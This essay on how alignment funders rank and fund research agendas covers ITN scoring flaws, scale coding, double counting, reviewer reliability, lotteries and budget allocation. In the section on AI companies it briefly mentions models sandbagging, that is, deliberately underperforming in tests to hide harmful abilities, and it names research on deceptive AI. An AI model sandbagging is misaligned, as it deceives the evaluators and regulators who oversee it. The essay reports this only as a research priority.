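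The IAPS survey used an agreement scale, which has no true zero. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores because they thought an area should do well on both to be a priority. But they could just as well have coded the answers from 0 to 4 as from 1 to 5, and some areas would then have changed places in the ranking even though the answers meant the same thing.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank, coded 1–5 | Rank, coded 0–4 | Rank if added |
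|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44th | 48th | joint 36th |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12th | 14th | joint 9th |

Taking one point off both scores lowers their product by their sum minus one. If two areas have the same product, the one with more uneven scores has the larger sum and so loses more. Recoding from 0 therefore works against areas that experts consider important but difficult, including much of the security work.

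The top of the ranking changes less when the coding starts at 0. The first eleven areas keep their places, and the 12th and 13th were already tied. Coding the answers from −2 to 2, with "neutral" as 0, as many surveys do, distorts the ranking much more because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. The study of optimization and loss landscapes, which came last of the 76 areas, would score 0.67, ahead of formal verification at 0.07 and supply chain integrity at 0. That ranking is clearly wrong, even though the coding behind it is as legitimate as the others.

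Agreement scores may not be on an interval scale. Going from "disagree" to "neutral" may take more or less evidence than going from "agree" to "strongly agree", but the team had to treat the steps as equal to calculate averages.

Risk matrices have a related weakness. Safety managers use these grids to rate each hazard's likelihood and severity, usually in a few broad bands, and then rank hazards by the combination. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox pointed out in 2008 that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Matrices do especially badly when the more likely hazards tend to be milder.

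Broad bands can mislead an alignment funder in the same way. Suppose the funder grades each agenda from 1 to 5 on importance, in bands of 20 units, and on the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve, in bands of two percentage points. An agenda with an importance of 59 and a share of 5.9% gets 3 on both, for a product of 9. Another, with an importance of 61 and a share of 4.1%, gets 4 and 3, for a product of 12. But doubling the first agenda's resources would gain 3.5 units of good, compared with 2.5 for the second. Such mistakes are most likely if the most important agendas also tend to be the hardest.

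### Which versions of ITN are safe

People use the name ITN for several different calculations, and these fail in different ways.

| Version | What can swap two agendas whose evidence hasn't changed |
|---|---|
| Estimated quantities, multiplied | Neither a third agenda nor a change of units |
| 80,000 Hours' logarithmic points, added | Neither of these, though rounding can create or break ties |
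| Agreement scores, multiplied | Giving the answers different numbers |
| Dots or grades, added | Changing the size of the steps between grades |
| Scores rescaled to the best and worst on the list, then added | Adding or removing a third agenda |

The formula for marginal cost-effectiveness avoids both problems if the funder fills it in with quantities. Importance in units of good, the share of the problem solved and current spending in dollars all have true zeros, and adding a fourth agenda to A, B and C doesn't change their scores of 1, 2 and 3. The points that 80,000 Hours uses also avoid both problems, as long as each number of points keeps the same meaning.

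Adding a third agenda can't reverse the order of two others in the IAPS ranking, because the team didn't rescale its averages to fit the list of agendas. The ranking's weakness is how the team coded the scores. Adding an agenda can't change the order under Hendrycks and Woodside's dot ratings either, but the difference between one dot and two may not equal the difference between two and three.

Raters can make an agenda's score depend on what else is on the list, even when the formula doesn't. An expert who has just read about a hopeless agenda may give the next one a 7 for tractability instead of a 5. This is less likely if raters estimate a quantity instead of giving a score out of 10. If a funder has to use scores, it should define 0 and 10 by actual outcomes, such as "no progress at all", and never by the best or worst agenda on the list.

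Funders who already have a scored list can test it in a spreadsheet. They can delete each agenda in turn, starting with the low-ranked ones nobody intends to fund, and recalculate the rest. They can then enter a leading agenda twice, which is close to Belton and Gear's original test. If the scores came from an agreement scale, they should also recode the scale to start at 0. If two agendas near the funding line swap places in any of these tests, the scores are no reason to prefer one to the other.

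## Checking for criteria that count the same thing twice

A ranking can pass all of those tests and still be wrong because two of its criteria measure the same thing, so an agenda that does well on both gets credit twice. Deleting agendas or recoding a scale won't reveal this, because the problem is the choice of criteria.

Scores on two criteria can rise and fall together for several reasons. The criteria may overlap in meaning, so that a single fact earns points on both, which is a reason to change the criteria. The raters may fail to keep the criteria apart, for example because of a halo effect, which is a reason to collect better ratings. Or the criteria may measure different things that happen to go together, as people's height and weight do, in which case the funder doesn't need to change anything.

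### What a weighted sum requires

Adding up scores makes sense only if the criteria are preferentially independent, a condition that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discussed at length in a 1976 textbook. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) defines this to mean that how much of one criterion someone would give up for another doesn't depend on a third. For example, someone choosing a flat might pay £50 more in rent to save ten minutes' travel, whatever the flat's size. If they would pay a different amount once the flat is big enough to work in, adding the scores will mislead. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states the general result that an additive score can represent a person's preferences if and only if all the criteria meet this condition.

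*Multi-criteria analysis* (Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues, 2009), a manual for the British government, uses a trifle to show why scores can't simply be added when criteria depend on each other. How much someone enjoys a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts won't predict which trifle they prefer. The warning sign is an expert who won't give a score on one criterion because "it depends" on another.

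The condition concerns what people value, not whether scores correlate across the options. *A multiple criteria approach for constructing a pandemic impact assessment composite indicator* (2021) describes a weighted sum that tracked Covid-19 in Portugal and included the numbers of patients in ordinary wards and in intensive care. The two numbers tend to rise in the same weeks, but no patient is counted in both, and each group places a separate burden on hospitals.

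The British manual has a good test for telling overlap from correlation. Suppose a drug company scores new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need, which usually go together. The analyst asks the company to imagine two compounds that have the same expected profit and differ only in how much medical need they meet. If the company prefers the one that meets more, it values medical need for its own sake, and medical need should be a separate criterion. If the company has no preference, the criterion only repeats commercial value. In 2024 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero replaced the manual with *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which likewise tells analysts to keep correlated criteria unless one clearly affects the other.

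The product in the ITN formula also meets the condition. An 11% rise in tractability always makes up for a 10% fall in importance, however neglected the agenda is. This is why adding logarithmic points works. Adding the raw quantities would give wrong results, because an extra percentage point of progress is worth 1 unit on agenda A, which has an importance of 100, but only 0.4 on agenda B.

Correlation does matter when a funder is unsure about a single agenda. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives the example of someone who, when choosing between gambles, prefers good health and wealth to come together. Correlation similarly affects the expected product of two uncertain quantities. Suppose an agenda's importance is equally likely to be 20 or 100, and doubling its resources is equally likely to solve 2% or 10% of its problem. The expected gain is 3.6 units if the two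 are unrelated, 5.2 if they are high or low together, and 2 if one is high whenever the other is low. Multiplying the averages gives 3.6 in all three cases. Importance and progress may rise together in research on deceptive AI, because if deception turns out to be common, the research matters more and researchers have more examples to study.

### How ITN counts spending twice

A funder who defines tractability as the progress a fixed sum would buy shouldn't also multiply by neglectedness, because that estimate of progress already reflects current spending. The next table shows how doing so affects the three invented agendas.

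| Agenda | Importance | Share solved per extra $1m | Importance × share | Multiplied by neglectedness again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 40 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 5% | 3 | 3 |

C's lead over A grows from 3 times to 30 times. The order stays the same here, but it would change if the list included a crowded agenda where more money would still do a lot of good. Suppose a fourth agenda receives $20 million a year and would gain 4 units from the next million. It should come first, but the extra multiplication cuts its score to 0.2 and puts it third.

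Adding a neglectedness column to the IAPS ranking would be the same mistake, though some correction for neglect would be justified where respondents didn't know how much money an area gets.

The test from the drug company also works here. Imagine two agendas that are equally important and would make equal progress with the next million, although one receives far less money. A funder with no preference between them doesn't need a separate criterion for neglectedness, but one who prefers the less-funded agenda should work out why. Perhaps the funder would learn more from it, or it would help start a new field, and either reason could be a criterion in its own right.

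80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting, but the more precise version can too. It suggests that what people learn from working on a problem can count towards the problem's importance, and it also gives the chance to learn as a reason to favour neglected problems. Funders should count the value of learning under only one of these criteria.

Defining tractability by what a doubling of resources would achieve avoids the overlap, though it can seem not to, because raters will ask about current spending. They need that figure to estimate the effect of a doubling, and asking for it doesn't mean they are giving credit for low spending.

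### Why important areas also look tractable

Across the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked, average importance and average tractability have a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.32 to 0.66. This interval assumes the areas are independent, but they aren't quite, because the same people rated several of them. Leaving out five low-scoring theoretical areas with only three raters each lowers the correlation slightly, to 0.47.

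One possible cause is the halo effect, and even a small one could change the ranking a lot. Pluralistic value alignment averaged 4 on both questions, so its promise score was 16 and it ranked 19th. If enthusiasm had added half a point to each average, its promise score would have been 20.25, enough for second place.

Some groups of raters may also be more generous than others. Every area in the survey's multi-agent category ranked in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues read this as growing concern about AI systems that interact with one another, but the handful of people who rated those areas may tend to give high scores.

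Or important areas may really be more tractable. It is easier to see how an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon than how a gap in the theory of agency could hurt anyone. A concrete danger is easier to take seriously, and it gives researchers something definite to test for.

The published averages can't show whether halo explains the correlation, but individual ratings would help. An analyst could randomly split each area's raters into two groups, then compare one group's importance scores with the other group's tractability scores. One person's halo can't link scores from different people, so if the correlation vanished, halo would be the likely cause of the original correlation. With four raters per area, each group would have only two, so the analyst would have to allow for a lot of extra noise.

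The analyst could correct for generous raters by subtracting each person's average score from their ratings. But a specialist's high average may be accurate, so the analyst would still need everyone to rate a few of the same agendas as a reference. None of these checks would detect enthusiasm that the whole field shares. For that, the funder would need evidence from outside the survey, such as whether money spent on the supposedly tractable areas produced more progress.

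One could also expect importance and tractability to be negatively correlated. If existing funders were well informed and wanted the same things as the respondents, they would already have funded the most important areas until another $10 million there did no more good than anywhere else. Important areas would then look less tractable per $10 million. Since the correlation is positive, either funders don't behave this way or the ratings don't measure what they are supposed to.

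### What other funders may know

The same reasoning makes neglectedness harder to interpret. If other funders are sensible, an agenda may have little money because it deserves little. A simple model from the effective altruism community shows how much this matters. Suppose the total good done by work on an agenda is

(q + u) × ln r,

where q is the agenda's importance and tractability as the funder sees them, combined into one number, u is whatever the funder's estimate misses, and r is what others spend. On average, u is zero. The next dollar does (q + u)/r of good. Writing n for neglectedness, or 1/r, the funder should expect the next dollar to do

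(q + E[u | n, q]) × n,

where E[u | n, q] is the average of u among agendas that look equally good to the funder and are equally neglected.

If other people's giving is unrelated to u, that average is zero, and the next dollar is worth q × n, the ordinary ITN score. But if others know something the funder doesn't, agendas with little money will tend to have a low u. The ordinary score is then too high for neglected agendas and too low for crowded ones.

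In the extreme case, all the other funders are fully informed, share the funder's values, and move their money around until the next dollar does the same good on every agenda they support. Neglectedness then doesn't help the funder choose among those agendas. Unfunded agendas are worse, since fully informed funders rejected them. The logarithmic formula can't represent them, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, but the argument holds for other kinds of diminishing returns.

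In the invented example, C scores three times as high as A. Informed funders with the same values would already have moved money from A to C if they agreed with those scores. If the funder trusts their judgment and its own estimate for A is right, doubling C's resources must solve about 1.7% of C's problem instead of 5%, so C scores 1, the same as A. By the same reasoning, B also scores 1. A funder who thinks the others are as likely to be right as it is should average the two sets of scores, which gives C 2 and B 1.5. C still ranks first, but it scores twice as high as A instead of three times.

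80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that society is so inefficient at doing good that neglect is still a good sign, other things being equal. It considers a difference in values the most important bad reason. It argues that someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person can expect to have ten times as much impact by working on it.

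The model supports this advice. If the funder considers only neglect that comes from a difference in values, low funding no longer suggests a low u, and neglectedness deserves its full weight again. A funder should therefore look for agendas that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how well the research would work.

In alignment, it matters a great deal who is neglecting an agenda. A new alignment funder probably shares most of the values of Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, so if Coefficient has studied an agenda and turned it down, that is evidence against the agenda. But Coefficient is short of staff, and an agenda nobody there has had time to look at is a much better prospect than one it rejected.

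### What AI companies leave undone

AI companies know more than outside funders about what works on the largest models, but they also have products to sell, so their choices are good evidence about only some agendas.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies have reason to avoid looking for harmful abilities that ordinary tests miss. Some models may hide such abilities by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If regulation depends on what a model can do, its developer may gain from understating its abilities and so invest too little in finding them. Companies do some of this research, including work at Anthropic that O'Brien and colleagues cite. Still, if they do too little, this incentive could explain why, even if the research is good. Sixteen respondents rated this area, more than rated any other, and it came sixth.

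Neglect is more worrying when success would make money. If a technique seems likely to make models follow instructions more reliably and no company uses it, companies have probably tried it or found a cheaper alternative. Since they publish little, an outside funder often can't tell whether they never tried an idea or abandoned it, though former employees may know.

A funder can also double count company research by including company staff when measuring how crowded an agenda is, then lowering its tractability because companies have already used up the easy ideas. With diminishing returns, the staff count already accounts for this, so the funder would mark the agenda down twice for the same research.

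### The case for a crude sum

This care may seem excessive, because in the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the statistician Howard Wainer argued that people can often predict outcomes well by giving the relevant factors equal weights and adding them up.

University admissions show why. *Predictive validities* (2009) examines attempts to predict American graduate students' grades from an admissions test, the GRE. Analysts had calculated the weights that best fitted each department's data, but these weights were erratic. In one chemistry department, they were 0.213 for the verbal score and −0.013 for the quantitative score. In another, they were −0.069 and 0.389. Simply adding the predictors together gave more reliable estimates.

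Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they don't change with each new sample. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) explains that they can do better than estimated weights when data are scarce and the estimation errors are larger than the real differences between the weights. Correlated criteria make such errors more likely, because when two factors move together it is hard to tell which is responsible. *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (Tsao, 2017) showed that a suitable average of their effects becomes easier to estimate as the correlation gets stronger.

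Positive correlation between criteria also makes the choice of weights matter less. Suppose importance and tractability vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.51, as in the IAPS survey. Giving importance twice the weight of tractability then produces totals that correlate at 0.98 with an equally weighted sum. That figure would be 0.95 if the criteria were uncorrelated and 0.87 if their correlation were −0.5. A shortlist may well be closer to the last case, because the funder has already removed the agendas that do badly on everything.

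Researchers disagree about how widely the argument applies. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Wainer claimed that equal weights help in almost any circumstances, while Pruzek and Frederick argued in 1978 that they help only in very limited ones.

Researchers could show that equal weights predicted students' performance because the students later received grades. Nobody has a comparable measure of success for alignment agendas, so funders can't check whether a simple sum of scores predicts anything. If a halo effect makes the criteria's scores correlate, different weights will give similar rankings because the scores all reflect the same enthusiasm.

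Equal weighting also assumes that a higher score on each criterion makes an agenda a better choice for funding, which may not be true of neglectedness. And the weights aren't really equal if two criteria measure the same thing. A funder who adds importance, fixed-sum tractability and neglectedness counts current spending twice, because it affects both tractability and neglectedness. Dawes and Wainer's argument is a good reason not to spend weeks fine-tuning weights, but it doesn't justify keeping a duplicate criterion.

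### Merging the criteria

*Multi-criteria analysis* recommends combining criteria that depend on each other. For ITN, this means asking one question instead of two: what share of the problem would the next $1 million solve? Raters should see current spending figures before they answer, and the funder should then drop the neglectedness score. The alternative is to have raters judge tractability as if they didn't know how neglected an agenda was, which is hard for people who know the field.

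The manual also suggests minimum standards. A funder could reject any agenda, however important, that has no team able to use the money. Agendas that pass wouldn't get extra points for having more teams.

The other solution is to stop scoring and estimate marginal cost-effectiveness directly. British government guidance now combines the two approaches, allowing MCDA for narrowing a long list but requiring cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. An alignment funder could likewise use importance and the merged question to cut 70 agendas to ten, then estimate what a specific grant to each would achieve. Each estimate should list the spending by others it already accounts for, so that nobody adds a bonus for neglect afterwards.

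## Judging how much of the ranking is noise

A funder who cuts 70 agendas to ten has to separate the tenth from the eleventh, and the scores are often too imprecise for that. In the IAPS survey, three people rated the top area's importance, and each gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.13 and its rank from first to joint fourth.

### Putting error bars on a score

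The sixth-ranked area, which covers finding abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, is a fairer test because 16 people rated it. O'Brien and colleagues published its averages, 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, and the variances of the individual ratings, 0.38 and 0.20. Variance measures how widely ratings spread around the average. Only one set of ratings fits these figures: seven 5s, eight 4s and a 3 for importance, and four 5s and twelve 4s for tractability.

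An average of 16 ratings is steadier than a single rating, and its variance is a sixteenth as large. That gives 0.024 for importance and 0.0125 for tractability. Promise is the product of the two averages, so tractability magnifies any error in importance, and importance magnifies any error in tractability. If the two errors are independent,

variance of promise ≈ (4.25² × 0.024) + (4.38² × 0.0125) = 0.43 + 0.24 = 0.67.

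The square root of this is the standard error, 0.82. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 18.59, from about 17.0 to 20.2. Scores in that range run from third place to sixteenth on the published list.

The same calculation works for the other areas with published variances.

| Research area | Raters | Promise | 95% interval | Places within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
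| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.7 | 16.9–22.5 | 1st–16th |
| Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.0–20.2 | 3rd–16th |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14–15 | 17.4 | 15.4–19.4 | 5th–25th |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 13.1 | 8.2–17.9 | 11th–71st |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 10.9 | 5.2–16.6 | 19th–75th |

These intervals are probably too narrow. The multiplier of 1.96 suits large samples, and the same people rated both importance and tractability, so the errors in the two ratings may be correlated. If each person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the sixth area's interval would widen to 16.6–20.5, which covers second place to seventeenth. The intervals also don't account for any difference between the 53 people who answered the survey and the hundreds who didn't.

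The ranking still gives some information about two areas whose intervals overlap. Oversight of AI agents leads the sixth area by 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.65 on that difference. Without other evidence, the funder should put the chance that oversight deserves the higher place at about three in four. Those odds are a weak reason to fund one area and reject the other.

The method fails for the top area because its three identical importance ratings have zero variance, so the formula gives the importance score no error. One remedy is to use a variance from areas with more raters. A variance of 0.5 for both questions gives an interval from 16.4 to 26.1, which extends past the maximum possible score of 25. The area could then rank anywhere in the top 18. Small samples produce extreme averages more often than large ones, and four of the top five areas and all of the bottom four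 had at most four raters on each question.

### When a wide spread is worth investigating

The wide interval in the table's fourth row, verifiable architectures, instead reflects a split among the experts. Only two sets of importance ratings fit the published figures, and in both, seven or eight of the twelve experts gave the area a 5, three or four gave it a 1 or a 2, and nobody gave it a 3. On tractability, five gave it a 5 and three gave it a 1. Asking another 50 people would make the average more precise but wouldn't resolve the split, so the funder would do better to find out which expectation divides the two camps.

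Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. They had predicted that reviewers chosen for their expertise in a proposal's subject would disagree less, but found that these reviewers disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more problems on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest proposals.

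Some funders go further and let one enthusiastic reviewer push through a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers this "golden ticket" since 2017. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. He ranked the papers in several ways, selected the top papers from each ranking until he had 10% of the number ICLR had accepted, and compared their later citations with those of papers drawn at random.

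Papers with the highest average scores were 6.6 percentile points above the random draw. Papers with one unusually keen reviewer were 1.1 points below it, and those with the widest spread of scores were 1.9 points above it. Neither of the last two differences was clearly distinguishable from zero, so the test gives funders no reason to award extra points for controversy. The test isn't decisive, though, because supporters of golden tickets hope for rare breakthroughs, while Wang measured average citations. He also could not find a citation record for about three in ten of the rejected papers.

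### How far reviewers of the same proposal agree

Alignment funders have little data on the reliability of their own scores, but other science funders have studied theirs for decades. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiment, which copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In it, 43 reviewers assessed 25 real applications and showed no agreement about quality. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

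*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by two members of the team (Carnes and Pier, 2017), reports how discussion changed reviewers' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached a consensus that the other panels didn't share, much as Baig and colleagues found with pairs of AI safety researchers.

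The experiment was a hard test of reviewer agreement, however. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* points out that the NIH had eventually funded every application, some at once and others after revision. Reviewers would probably agree more about a set that included some bad applications.

Hesselberg's team had such a pile, with 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications before exclusions. They estimated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviews:

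reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one review. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. They actually had three to five.

If a single rating in the IAPS survey is about as reliable as a review at Norway's Research Council (0.23), an area's average rating has a reliability of 0.60 with five raters and 0.83 with 16. Nobody has measured the reliability of a single rating for alignment, and it could well be lower than 0.23, since rating a whole field is a vaguer task than rating a proposal.

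The Norwegian results also suggest that correcting for harsh and generous reviewers achieves little. Removing all habitual differences in strictness would have cut disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most of the disagreement came from particular reviewers reacting differently to particular applications. Common reference agendas are still useful when different people rate different areas, as in the IAPS survey.

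*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reported high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grants and suggested that the high quality of the proposals might partly explain it. But reviewers who give nearly everything a high score can agree closely without telling good proposals from better ones. One of the Norwegian funders had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its scores covered a narrow range. The IAPS areas with the strongest consensus all have high averages, so they could have the same problem.

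### Whether better scores lead to better research

Reliable scores are useful only if they predict results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that better scores were associated with better results, even after controlling for the applicant's track record. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations.

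In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored in the top fifth and found that scores predicted productivity poorly. In a companion article, *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) described the predictions as scarcely better than chance.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small average difference across 100,000 grants can be real and still be nearly useless for choosing between two good proposals. A funder with a shortlist of ten agendas faces something much closer to that choice.

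Both analyses are limited because funders see results only from the projects they supported. Wang describes an exception from 2009, when temporary US stimulus money let the NIH's heart and lung institute fund 165 grants that its ranking would have rejected, alongside 458 that had qualified normally. Later researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per dollar. Wang's own results for rejected papers are more favourable to scoring, since selecting by average score identified better-cited papers even among the rejects, with an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

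Even if the ranking of alignment proposals strongly predicted their citations, that would be weak evidence that the ranking was good, because a heavily cited technique may do nothing to make a superhuman system safe.

### How many raters a stable ranking needs

Health researchers have studied how noisy rankings are under the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method. Experts answer simple questions about each research idea, such as whether it could substantially reduce disease, and the organisers rank the ideas by the share of favourable answers. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) used data from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas about newborn health. For each sample size they tested, they drew 1,000 random samples of those experts and compared the resulting rankings with the full group's.

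A typical sample of 15 experts put 12 of the full group's top 20 ideas in its own top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. The overlap rose to 15 with 55 experts and then hardly improved. The order of the whole list stabilized with slightly fewer experts, reaching a correlation of 0.95 with the full group's ranking at 45.

People often cite this as evidence that 45 to 55 experts are enough. That may be true for choosing a broad group of promising ideas, but a quarter of the top 20 still changed from sample to sample, and the result comes from a single exercise. The IAPS survey had 53 respondents, which is within that range, but each area got only about five ratings. In the CHNRI exercise, every expert was asked about all 205 ideas.

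Adding more raters also doesn't fix an unbalanced panel. Experts in rich countries and those in poorer ones had only 8 of their top 20 ideas in common. Those in poorer countries were much more optimistic about how much good the research could do, with a median score of 54 out of 100 compared with 32. An alignment funder could recruit 50 people from AI companies and get a very stable ranking, but 50 academics might have produced a different one. The funder should therefore rank the agendas separately for each group before pooling the groups.

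### Replacing ranks with tiers

A funder can test how fragile a ranking is in an afternoon, starting with changing the weights. If importance counts double in the IAPS results, so that promise becomes importance × importance × tractability, research on how language models reason rises from 12th place to 5th. If tractability counts double instead, it falls to 22nd. The same four areas lead the list both times, which is some evidence that their lead doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

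A funder who estimates quantities instead of scores has no weights to change and should vary the estimates instead. It helps to work out how wrong each estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the invented example, agenda C scores 3 because the funder estimates that doubling its resources would solve 5% of its problem. If the true figure is below 3.3%, C loses first place to B. The funder can then ask the experts whether they are confident that the figure is at least 3.3%, which is easier to answer than whether 5% is exactly right.

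Next, the funder can vary everything at once. Suppose A, B and C score 1, 2 and 3, and each true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of three of its score. If the errors are unrelated, C has a 76% chance of being better than A and a 60% chance of being better than B, so an honest report would put all three in one tier.

With a longer list, a computer can redraw the scores thousands of times and count how often each agenda makes the cut. An Australian analysis that Wang cites did this for 2,705 grant applications by simulating different draws of reviewers. It found that 9% of the applications won funding every time, and that 59% of those awarded grants would sometimes have missed out. An alignment funder can put agendas that nearly always make the cut in a top tier and those that almost never do in a bottom tier. Staff should spend most of their remaining time on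 the agendas in between.

Varying the weights and scores can't reveal an error that all the raters share.

### Drawing lots near the funding line

Some funders choose among near-ties at random. The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a lottery for fellowship proposals close to its funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) develops a way to decide which proposals should enter the lottery.

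Their statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's scoring habits and random error. Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal, with a probability attached to each. From these the team calculates an expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the chance that the rival is at least as good.

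For the three invented agendas, this changes the ranks from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.6 for C, 1.9 for B and 2.4 for A. The new ranks are close together, which shows that the original order meant little.

The funder then draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Any proposal whose 50% interval crosses the line goes into the lottery. When Heyard's team tried this on a 2020 fellowship call, three of the five panels didn't need a lottery. The medicine panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. With this method, it would fund five outright, reject five, and draw two of the remaining four at random.

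The team says it chose a 50% interval for political reasons, because lotteries are controversial and a wider interval would have put more proposals into the draw. The method improves the ranking only slightly. In simulations with 50 proposals and ten assessors, it missed a proposal's true rank by about 1.9 places, compared with 2.1 for simple averages. Its main advantages are that it shows the uncertainty and spares panels long arguments over proposals they can't tell apart. But it needs far more data than most alignment funders collect. The fellowship panels had 14 to 29 members, and nearly all of them scored every proposal discussed.

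A more ambitious argument for randomness is that it finds better science. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin simulated a funding body choosing which researchers get to explore a landscape, where each location is a possible project and its height is the significance of what the project would discover. He reports that funding with a random element did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. Random selection sometimes sends researchers to new areas, while a funder who relies on past success keeps sending them to familiar ones.

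Alignment looks like a large, poorly mapped landscape, so the result may apply to it. But Avin (2018) acknowledges in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* that such models are fairly abstract. A model that counts only discoveries also leaves out the harm research can do by speeding up dangerous capabilities. Wang's random draw from all the rejected papers did worse than following the average scores, which is a reason to limit any lottery to proposals near the funding line.

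### When a lottery is the wrong tool

A lottery suits a funder with many small, similar grants. The Alignment Project had hundreds of applications and fairly small grants, so it could reasonably have drawn lots among the last few proposals on its shortlist. No single draw would have mattered much, and the reviewers would have saved some time.

A lottery suits a choice between whole agendas much less well. It would have made little sense to decide Coefficient Giving's record grant to Resolution that way, for example. A funder making three large grants a year can't expect its luck to even out. If two $20 million proposals look equally good, spending $200,000 (1% of the grant) on further investigation may well reveal which is better. Tossing a coin would save that money but give up the chance to learn.

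Agendas with equal scores may also differ in how much they add to a funder's portfolio. Suppose an interpretability agenda and an agent foundations agenda tie, and the funder already supports five interpretability teams. A sixth might repeat the others' work or fail for the same reason they do. A lottery would give the two agendas equal chances, although the funder has a good reason to prefer agent foundations.

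## Dividing the budget among several agendas

A ranking can't express that kind of preference, because it scores each agenda as if the funder supported nothing else. It also doesn't show how much money each agenda should get. A funder with $10 million needs a portfolio, a set of grants chosen for their combined result. The best portfolio can be very different from the top-ranked agendas.

### How far down the list to go

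The invented agenda C ranks first by marginal cost-effectiveness, B second and A last. If returns are logarithmic, giving C all $10 million would raise its spending from $1 million to $11 million, about three and a half doublings, and do 10.4 units of good. Each added million would do less good than the one before, falling from 3 units for the first added million to only 0.4 for the tenth.

The next table shows how much each additional million would gain. Doubling spending on A would gain 10 units, compared with 4 for B and 3 for C.

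| Agenda | Spending now | 1st extra million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| B | $2m | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| C | $1m | 3.00 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

The funder can hand out the budget a million at a time, always picking the highest number left in the table. C gets the first million, B the second, C the third and B the fourth. The fifth goes to A, because A's first million adds more than a third million would for B or C. After ten rounds, A has $4 million and the others have $3 million each, for a total gain of 16.1 units.

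Smaller slices give the exact answer. If doubling an agenda's spending gains g units, and total spending on it is T, the next dollar gains

g / (T × ln 2).

If the next dollar would gain more on B than on A, the funder should move a dollar from A to B. In the best division no such move helps, so the next dollar gains the same on every agenda that gets a grant. This requires total spending, old and new, on each agenda to be proportional to its g. The three values of g add up to 17, and total spending with the new money is $23 million, so each agenda should end up with about $1.35 million for every unit of g.

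| Agenda | g | Spending now | Best total | Grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $10m | $13.5m | $3.5m | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | $2m | $5.4m | $3.4m | 5.7 |
| C | 3 | $1m | $4.1m | $3.1m | 6.1 |

This division gains 16.2 units, over 50% more than giving everything to C. A ranks last but gets the largest grant, because it can absorb a lot of money before its returns fall much.

The best split also depends on the size of the budget. C should get all of the first $0.5 million, and B and C should share the rest of the first $4 million. At that point B and C have each received $2 million, total spending on A, B and C is $10 million, $4 million and $3 million, and A qualifies for funding. A should get 59 cents of every dollar after that, so a funder with $100 million should give A more than half of it.

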